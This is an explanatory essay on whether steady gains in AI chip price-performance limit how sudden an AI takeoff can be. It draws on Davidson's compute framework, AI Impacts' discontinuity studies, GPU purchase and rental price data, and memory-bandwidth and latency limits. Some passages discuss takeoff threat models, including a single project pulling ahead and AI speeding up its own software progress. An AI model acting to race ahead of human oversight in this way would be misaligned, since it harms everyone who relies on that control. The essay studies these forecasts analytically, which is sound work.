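# Does steady progress in hardware price-performance limit how sudden an AI takeoff can be?

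## What is the argument from steady hardware progress?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long one would last. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades and many inventors, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a few hours to a few years, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. One argument for a gradual takeoff is that the computing power a dollar buys has grown at a fairly regular pace for decades. If AI ability depends on computing power, it should grow fairly regularly too.

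### Compute, price and scaling

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these steps it performs per second. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI training, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, each capable of 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in all. The training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At full speed the chips would have finished in 32 days, but real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed and so take longer. The leading models of 2024 needed perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifteen times as much as GPT-4.

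Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits a huge body of examples. Running the model means using the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer pays for training up front and then pays a little for each use, so hardware affects both how capable a model the developer can train and how many copies can run at once.

Price-performance is the computing performance one dollar buys, such as FLOP/s per dollar of chip price. For a training run, the useful measure is how many FLOP each dollar of the budget buys.

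Then there is scaling, the regularity that makes compute look like such a good guide to ability. When developers train larger models on more data, the models' error (how badly they predict the next word in text they have not seen, for a language model) falls along a smooth curve, roughly

error = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller runs, and the floor is error that no amount of compute removes. Suppose b is 0.05. Then every tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%, and a developer can estimate what a large run will achieve before paying for it. Prediction error is some distance from the ability to do a job, however, and part of the dispute is about that distance.

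### The argument and its missing pieces

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. What an AI system can do depends on the compute behind it.
2. The compute a developer can afford depends on price-performance.
3. Price-performance improves steadily.
4. So what AI systems can do improves steadily, without sudden leaps.

The research group AI Impacts touches on a version of this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which reviews reasons to expect a jump near AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any mental task as well as a person). The review grants that if researchers already have the right basic algorithm and lack only enough hardware to run it, we should ordinarily expect continuous progress as the hardware accumulates.

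The four lines don't quite make a valid argument. Ability can depend on compute and on other things as well, and a developer can get more compute at today's prices just by spending more. To see what is missing it helps to write down everything that goes into a training run. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, does this with one identity:

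effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a given amount of compute yields. If better training methods let a developer match an old result with a tenth of the FLOP, each FLOP now counts for ten. Ability is then some function of effective compute. Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency

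Effective compute grows steadily if spending, algorithms and hardware price-performance all improve steadily, but the hardware price trend is evidence about only the last of these, which is also the smallest contributor. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, break down the growth of the largest training runs over the decade to the early 2020s. Effective compute grew about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. Spending contributed roughly 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper compute 0.1. Falling prices alone would have raised effective compute by about a quarter each year.

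A defender of the argument can still argue that spending will grow faster than hardware price-performance only for a while. A developer that keeps raising its budget eventually uses a large share of the world's AI chips, and then has to wait for more and better ones. In a simple version of Davidson's model, where AI does not yet speed up research, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year once the developer reaches this limit. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

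AI Impacts argues that if adding hardware brought outsized returns, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level, so there would be little left to add all at once.

Algorithmic progress is harder to characterize, but it may also depend on hardware, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. If the most important methods only show their benefits in large models, then compute limits how quickly researchers can discover them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this possibility as a crux for whether software alone could drive a fast takeoff.

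In the strong form of the argument, AI ability rises smoothly with effective compute, and hardware prices fall steadily. Spending is limited by the world's supply of chips, and algorithmic progress is limited by the compute available for experiments. A developer trying to get far ahead suddenly would therefore have to wait for hardware, whichever route it took. I think this is a serious argument that rests on much more than an extrapolated price chart.

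Each reply to it attacks a particular link:

| What the argument needs | What critics answer |
|---|---|
| Ability rises smoothly with effective compute | Abilities can appear at thresholds |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises slowly, or only as fast as compute allows | AI that improves AI software could speed progress up on the chips that already exist |
| Spending rises slowly, or soon hits a ceiling | A government or company could raise its budget many times over in a short time |
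| Developers already use the hardware worth using | Spare hardware could be waiting when a new method arrives |
| FLOP per dollar rises steadily | AI could design better chips and break the trend |

Davidson's framework can't settle the question of thresholds, because it assumes that ability improves continuously. Others assert outright that it does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* objects to the claim that intelligence uses compute in predictable ways and that progress is largely smooth, saying it looks irrelevant or false when humans are compared with chimpanzees.

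Yudkowsky objects that the price trend depends on how much thought human engineers put into the problem and is not a law of nature. Transistor density doubled about every year and a half with humans doing the work, and there is little reason to expect the same pace from minds that think a million times faster. Astral Codex Ten adds that other inputs would then become the limit.

The question is still debated. In May 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued about it publicly with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects AI's need for compute to constrain the speed of takeoff. Soares replied that minds far more efficient than today's AI are possible, which in terms of the identity is a point about how high algorithmic efficiency could go. This is compatible with much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh expects, because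 such a mind may be possible but still take years of compute-hungry experiments to find. If AI researchers could find it mostly by thinking, compute would constrain takeoff less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a model in which unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold, which would still leave room for a very quick takeoff.

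Forecasters also routinely use the hardware argument implicitly. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* compares the effective compute of future models on a logarithmic scale and infers that the step from the 2028 to the 2031 model may be about 1.5 times smaller than the step from the 2026 to the 2028 model. It adds the caveat that algorithmic advances can arrive suddenly at any time.

### Sudden, fast and local

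"AI cannot leap ahead suddenly" can mean at least three things, and steady hardware bears on them quite differently.

The argument can mean that progress will not be discontinuous. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

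How many years a technology is ahead of its trend depends on which curve one extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing along a hyperbola, which approaches infinity at a fixed date.

AI Impacts at first judged jumps of more than about ten years' progress to be rare, having verified around five. Its larger investigation covered 38 trends and found at least one such jump in 20 of them. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century's progress that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Clear jumps of a century or more occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. That rate is probably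 too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends they suspected of having jumps. The two AI trends they checked, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump above ten years, but this is a small sample, and the image-recognition record covered only two previous years of competition.

For AI, the choice of trend matters a lot. At the growth rates in Davidson's slides, a tenfold jump in training compute equals ten years of falling prices, but only one year of growth in effective compute. To get ten years ahead of the effective-compute trend, a developer would need a ten-billion-fold jump. A low base rate for ten-year discontinuities therefore rules out much less than it seems to, because even a jump of two or three years on such a steep trend would be huge.

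The second meaning is that progress will not be fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore mean the world economy growing faster than it ever has, though a few individual countries have matched that pace for a time. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

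The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the words differently. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but could be fast or slow by Christiano's test. Larsen objects in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that Christiano's test is arbitrary and that the whole vocabulary of takeoff speeds is unclear. The objection has some force, but both sides could at least check whether a takeoff meets the test.

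Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson puts about 15% on a takeoff of under a year even if progress is continuous, measuring takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. A steady price trend is no evidence against a fast takeoff, since a steady rate can be high.

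The third meaning is that no single project will leave the rest of the world behind. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues against what he calls a "local explosion", in which the leap comes from a single machine built by a single project. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a version of this scenario from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. In that version, a small team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its own AI system.

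Local and fast takeoffs are distinct, though people often associate them. A dozen companies could advance rapidly together, or one company could pull slowly ahead over twenty years. The need for compute counts most against a takeoff by the small team Hanson describes. If ability takes a great deal of hardware, a team with a tiny share of the world's chips cannot overtake everyone else unless its innovation makes each chip worth vastly more than a rival's. A company or government that already owns a large share of the chips could pull away with a much smaller advance.

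## How steady has the price of AI computing been?

A premise of the argument is that price-performance improves steadily. Estimates of the rate of improvement range from 15% to 78% a year, depending on the period and the chips studied. For the chips AI developers buy, progress has come in bursts.

### Estimates from before the AI boom

For the quarter-century before 2017, the computing power a dollar bought grew tenfold about every four years. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) examined whether this was still happening. It used launch prices and theoretical top speeds for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games that now do most AI work, and tracked the best value available at each date. By then, a tenfold improvement seemed to take 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, from the benchmarking service Passmark, gave 12 years.

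This is a big slowdown, from about 78% a year to between 15% and 26%, but the data were poor. Grace (2017), writing about the same investigation, called the search for prices and speeds "a real mess", in which fixing one error mostly turned up several more. Grace also suggested that charts of computing prices usually look smooth because they cover such a large range. On a chart spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, the overall slope still shows even when points are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Over five years, the same errors would hide any real progress. A smooth seventy-year chart is therefore weak evidence that prices fell smoothly within any given five years.

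In a 2022 analysis of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar grew faster, doubling every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). That is about 33% a year, or tenfold in about eight years.

The two estimates differ partly because they track different chips. AI Impacts followed the best value available at each date, while the 2022 analysis fitted a line through every model with a known price. The choice of chips matters a lot even within the 2022 data. The top GPUs doubled their performance per dollar only every 2.95 years, which is almost exactly the fast end of AI Impacts' range. The GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used doubled theirs every 2.07 years, but that estimate is based on only 26 GPUs and has an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. The 2022 analysis also includes four more years of chips. It's hard to say how much of the gap each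 cause explains, and some of it may be error because the data are so noisy.

Both headline figures also count only arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, known as single precision. This is a flaw because AI developers have largely moved to shorter numbers, which newer chips process much faster on dedicated circuits, and neither figure includes that gain.

| Period and hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time |
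|---|---|---|
| 75 years to 2017, computing in general | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 25 years to 2017, computing in general | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Roughly the decade to 2017, best-value GPUs | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| 2006–2021, 470 GPU models | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 2006–2021, 26 GPUs common in AI research | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 2023–2025, AI chips weighted by sales | 49% | 1.7 years |

### What buyers got for a dollar, 2023 to 2025

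The last row comes from a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which has the best data so far on the chips behind today's AI. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and weights each by how many units the maker sold. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides all the performance sold by all the money spent:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

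An excellent chip that few people buy therefore barely moves the average. The average is a good measure of how much computing the industry's money bought, but it can miss the best deal available.

Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ either way. This means a manufacturer can't make a new chip look better than it is just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. The drawback is that the score also stays the same when a developer learns to train models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the operations they get from the same chip. The figures are also peaks from specification sheets, while the speed of real workloads also depends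 on memory bandwidth and the links between chips, which have their own trends.

Each price is what the chip's first owner paid, excluding the rest of the server. Most of these chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates their prices from reported deals, executives' statements and order values. It puts the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Every other chip has a single price for all years, so later discounts aren't included. For Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, the price is roughly what they pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin, so the in-house chips look like better value than they would be for an outside customer.

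On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The best-fitting exponential trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But growth was rarely close to that rate during those three years. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year.

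Sales data show that average performance per dollar rose because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Its first version, the GB200, offered about 1.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and its second, the GB300, offered 2.3 times. The table below combines Epoch AI's chip-by-chip figures into one average for each quarter, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
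|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose by only about 2%. This is what we would expect if progress comes in steps, with little change until the next generation ships in volume.

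The best price-performance available improved at different times from the average. Google's TPU v6e entered Epoch AI's data in the third quarter of 2024 with nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, and no chip had beaten it by the end of 2025. The best price-performance therefore didn't improve while the average doubled. Epoch AI's pricing method accounts for some of the TPU's lead, but not for the timing of these changes.

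How big was the Blackwell jump? Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2024. The number of years of trend growth this equals is

ln(1.91) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 1.6 years

The gain took one year, so it put the average about 0.6 years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method of measuring discontinuities. To get ten years ahead, the average would have to jump to 54 times the trend level.

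This comparison is partly circular, because the 49% trend includes the jump. At the 33% a year from the 470-GPU analysis, the gain equals 2.3 years of progress, and at AI Impacts' slowest rate it equals 4.5. At the 6% a year that came just before the jump, it equals eleven years, which would just qualify as a ten-year discontinuity. I wouldn't put much weight on that last figure, since six quarters within a single chip generation are hardly a trend. But it shows how easily someone could find a dramatic jump in this series by choosing a short enough baseline.

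### Rents went the other way in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, and rents respond to scarcity much faster than purchase prices do. On the composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, renting an H100 cost $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $4.77 in the second quarter of 2024. Renters got 39% more computing per dollar from the same chip in under a year, while buyers gained almost nothing. The index then fell to about $2.80 by mid-2025 and stopped falling. One-year contracts hit a low of $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026.

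Rents for Blackwell chips rose far more. According to the investor Tunguz, the price index run by Ornn, a company that tracks rental deals, put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April. For anyone paying the higher price, this 114% rise in six weeks undid about 1.9 years of progress at Epoch AI's 49% rate. Tunguz reports in *How Large is the AI Circle?* that Ornn's B200 price had reached $8.77 by 20 October, which was 3.8 times the March price and undid more than three years of progress.

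Prices rose unevenly. Rents for the H200, an upgraded H100, dropped from $7 to about $4 in three weeks in May, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. But in September, 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported that the cloud company Nebius had announced increases of 17% to 21% in its GPU list prices. Even the H100, by then at least three and a half years old, went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour.

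Rents then fell. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the rental market, reported that SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips on a large scale, had cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%. On Ornn's index, rents for the B300, the later Blackwell model, were down 24% from mid-October. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese business news report. It attributed the fall to new supply rather than weak demand.

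The drop was uneven and, so far, small compared with the earlier rise. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rental price fell 5.7%, but the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the H200's rose 14.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the $9.52 figure is comparable with Ornn's, a B200 still cost about four times as much to rent as it had in March. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rents were falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs without fast networking, and still rising steeply for large, well-connected clusters, which developers need to train frontier models.

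These rents are only rough measures. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The short-term market was also thin for most of 2026, because large AI labs and cloud companies had tied up nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years, according to 华尔街见闻. A lab with such a contract could ignore the spot price unless it suddenly wanted much more computing than it had reserved, which is the case that matters most for a sudden takeoff. Prices may rise instead of falling just when a lab tries to leap ahead by renting.

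AI did not become more expensive when hardware did. According to Parekh, B200 rental prices rose 48% between late August and late November, while the prices Anthropic charged for its models' output fell 49%. Anthropic's prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to costs. Still, it would be hard to tell from one series whether the other was rising or falling.

### Over what period is "steady" true?

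The claim of steady progress roughly holds over a decade. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as its P100, from 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates this as 37 times the performance per dollar, which is again about 49% a year over nine years. Two hand-picked chips don't prove much, and the older estimates show that one decade's rate can be several times another's. Still, a prediction of large gains over ten years would have been correct.

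Price-performance doesn't improve steadily over one or two years. A buyer may see no improvement or a doubling, depending on when the next chip generation arrives. Over a few weeks, rental prices can double or fall by nearly half. Many of the takeoffs people debate would last a year or two at most, which is within a single hardware generation, so the long-run trend would be a poor guide to the price of computing during them.

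But these price swings are small compared with the growth of effective compute, which was roughly tenfold a year up to the early 2020s. At that pace, the 91% gain of 2025 equals less than three and a half months of progress, and the part above trend equals less than six weeks. A year with no price improvement delays progress by about two months. Even a developer that had to pay the full 3.8-fold rise in B200 rents on a fixed budget would lose only about seven months.

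Spending changed much more than prices did. In Epoch AI's data, the total performance of the chips sold in 2025 was about twelve times that of the chips sold in 2023, because buyers spent five times as much and each dollar bought about 2.4 times as much performance.

A defender of the argument can therefore concede that hardware prices don't improve smoothly and claim only that they don't improve by huge amounts all at once. The purchase data support this weaker claim. In the best four quarters of the series, from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, prices improved by a factor of 2.2.

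## Which measure of hardware limits what AI can do?

The price trends discussed so far all measure arithmetic. But a chip also has to move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, and a large AI system has to move data between chips. If moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, faster arithmetic makes no difference. FLOP per dollar can therefore rise without a dollar buying any more useful work. Faster data movement can also make useful work per dollar jump while FLOP per dollar stays the same.

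### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a 2008 paper on processor performance, gave a simple way to tell which limit applies. Count how many operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from main memory. Then

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move each second between its memory and its arithmetic units. A roofline graph plots the maximum speed a program can reach against the number of operations it performs per byte moved. The bandwidth limit is a slanted line that rises to meet the flat line of peak arithmetic speed. Programs to the left of the corner are limited by bandwidth, and programs to the right are limited by arithmetic speed.

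The paper compares two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and the newer Opteron X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate of the X2 but the same memory bandwidth. The corner moved from 1.0 operations per byte to 4.4, so a program that performed half an operation per byte ran no faster on the X4. If the two chips had cost the same, FLOP per dollar would have quadrupled without speeding up that program.

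### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write each token, a conventional model performs about two operations with every one of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a single Nvidia H100. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the chip's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second and its peak speed on 8-bit numbers as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For one user, the two limits are:

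bandwidth: 3.35 × 10¹² ÷ (70 × 10⁹) ≈ 48 tokens a second

arithmetic: 2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 14,000 tokens a second

The chip generates 48 tokens a second while using about a third of 1% of its arithmetic capacity. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster.

Serving many users at once closes the gap. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users but the number of parameter reads stays the same.

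| Users served at once | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Share of peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 48 | 480 | 3% |
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 | 34% |
| 300 | 48 | 14,300 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 14,300 | 100% |

Users start to slow each other down only when there are more than about 300 of them at once. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same rule of thumb: arithmetic becomes the limit at around 240 tokens at a time on Google's chips and closer to 300 on GPUs.

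The table is too optimistic, though, because it leaves out the key-value cache, which is what the model has to store about each conversation. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. Users with different conversations can't share one. Suppose each cache takes 1 gigabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model fills 70, so only ten users fit. The chip has to read all 80 gigabytes to write one token for each user, so it writes 42 tokens a second per user and about 420 in total, or 3% of what its arithmetic speed would allow. Caches can be far bigger than this, and according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), they can rival the model itself in size.

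Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic often limits how fast a model reads a prompt, because it processes all the tokens together, while bandwidth limits how fast it writes the response. A single request can therefore run into both limits within a few seconds.

As a result, a count of operations can be quite misleading about speed. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran two older language models of nearly the same size on one Intel processor. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes text one token at a time. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch far more data. The test served one user at a time, which is the worst case for GPT-2.

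### The memory wall

FLOP per dollar is not a fair guide to progress, because arithmetic and bandwidth improve at different rates. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that processors would run into a "memory wall". Even if a processor finds 80% of its data in fast memory nearby, they argued, the other 20% sets its speed once fetching it takes more than five cycles. Processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving much faster, and Wulf and McKee noted that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially".

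Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against about twenty years of server hardware. Peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. A program that did just enough work per byte from memory to keep the arithmetic units busy at the start of that period would need to do 600 times as much per byte by the end.

Other datasets show the same ordering. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a paper on running self-driving cars from remote data centers, fits growth rates to Nvidia's chips from the A100 (2020) to the B300 (2025). The table converts all of these to growth per year.

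| Hardware | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers over 20 years (Gholami and colleagues) | 73% | – | 26% | 18% |
| Machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 (Epoch AI) | 35% | 19% | 18% | 12% |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2012–2022 (Ma and Patterson) | 55% | – | 33% | – |
| Nvidia A100 to B300, 2020–2025 (*Can the Cloud Drive?*) | 64% | 29% | 31% | – |

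The arithmetic column varies so much partly because the rows are for operations on numbers of different lengths. Epoch AI's 12% for links covers only PCI Express, the standard connection inside a computer, which went from 32 gigabytes a second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. Nvidia's NVLink already carried 900 gigabytes a second on the H100, so buyers of high-end chips saw much faster progress.

The gap between memory and arithmetic looks even wider per dollar. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that memory capacity per dollar grew about 5.8% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar about 5.6%. At that rate, bandwidth per dollar takes nearly thirteen years to double, while Epoch AI finds that arithmetic per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The two figures cover different chips and periods, so the true gap could be smaller. But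 recent prices don't suggest that memory is catching up. Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits next to an AI chip, cost 35% more per unit of bandwidth in 2025 than in 2023, while ordinary memory got cheaper.

The memory wall has not yet stopped progress, partly because developers have learned to do more with each byte. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter instead of one doubles its speed for a single user, to 96 tokens a second. Gholami and colleagues say that developers can do this with little loss of accuracy but that going much below half a byte is hard, so this gain is running out.

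The other reason is that buyers can buy more memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 had reached 70 million terabytes a second by March 2026 and was growing 4.1-fold a year. The world's capacity to run AI models has therefore grown quickly, even though bandwidth per chip and per dollar has grown slowly.

### How large can a training run get?

Training makes much better use of a chip's arithmetic capacity than generating text does, because the whole text is available from the start and the model can process millions of tokens together. But a large run divides this work among tens of thousands of chips or more, and dividing it eventually causes new problems.

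Developers can split a training run by giving each chip different examples, a different slice of each layer of the model, or different layers. The more chips they use, the smaller each chip's share of the arithmetic, and the more data it has to exchange for each operation it performs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best way to split a three-month run. In it, H100s in standard servers start to lose a substantial part of their speed at a run size of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

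Well beyond that is a hard limit from latency, the delay before a message or a calculation finishes however small it is. The argument uses a few round numbers:

1. The model has 100 blocks of two matrix multiplications each. Training runs through them forwards and then backwards, which makes 400 steps that have to happen in order.
2. Each step takes at least 9 millionths of a second, so one pass takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second.
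3. Three months therefore has room for about 2.2 billion passes. At 4 million tokens per pass, the model can train on at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A standard rule for spending compute well is 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives a model of 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run comes to roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding more chips can't overcome this limit, because the steps must run one after another. The limit shrinks with the square of the latency and grows with the square of the time available, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month run.

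Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the leading 2024 models to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2026 or in 2027, and would reach the latency limit about four years later. Money may run out first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

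Both limits also depend on an assumption about software. A developer can use more chips at once if the model learns from more tokens in each pass, but beyond some batch size the extra tokens stop helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this useful batch size grows by about half for each tenfold increase in training compute, while researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it roughly doubles. Under DeepSeek's figure, chips don't start losing speed until training compute reaches 3 × 10³³ FLOP, over a hundred thousand times the threshold under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption. They consider DeepSeek's figure rather optimistic, but it raises the threshold more than any hardware improvement they simulated, and few people have studied how fast the useful batch size grows.

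### Reinforcement learning and long-running agents

Developers now do a lot of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is the same token-by-token work as serving users. Each update changes the model, so it has to keep generating new rollouts.

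Rollouts take up much of the time in reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step, and its own smaller tests gave 49% and 58%. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the limit on rollout speed mainly to memory bandwidth. A chip's specified FLOP/s can therefore be a poor guide to how fast this kind of training runs.

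Adding chips gives only a limited speedup because some attempts are far longer than others. At 48 tokens a second, an attempt of 40,000 tokens takes 14 minutes, and another thousand chips working on other attempts won't shorten it. In the runs behind *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer long attempts took up 30% to 80% of the rollout time while most of the GPUs sat idle. Spreading those attempts over the idle chips, and using numbers with fewer bits, cut rollout time by only 5% to 10%. In *ROSE* (2026), extra GPUs helped more with agents, which take many steps and use outside tools, cutting the rollout stage from 607 seconds to 435.

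These measurements come from synchronous training, in which every update waits for the slowest attempt. A developer can avoid some of the waiting by cutting long attempts short or finishing them in a later round. *psRL* (2026) argues that the usual assumption that rollouts are the main bottleneck does not hold in modern agent training, so speeding them up is no longer enough. The balance probably varies a lot between developers, and the largest labs rarely publish theirs.

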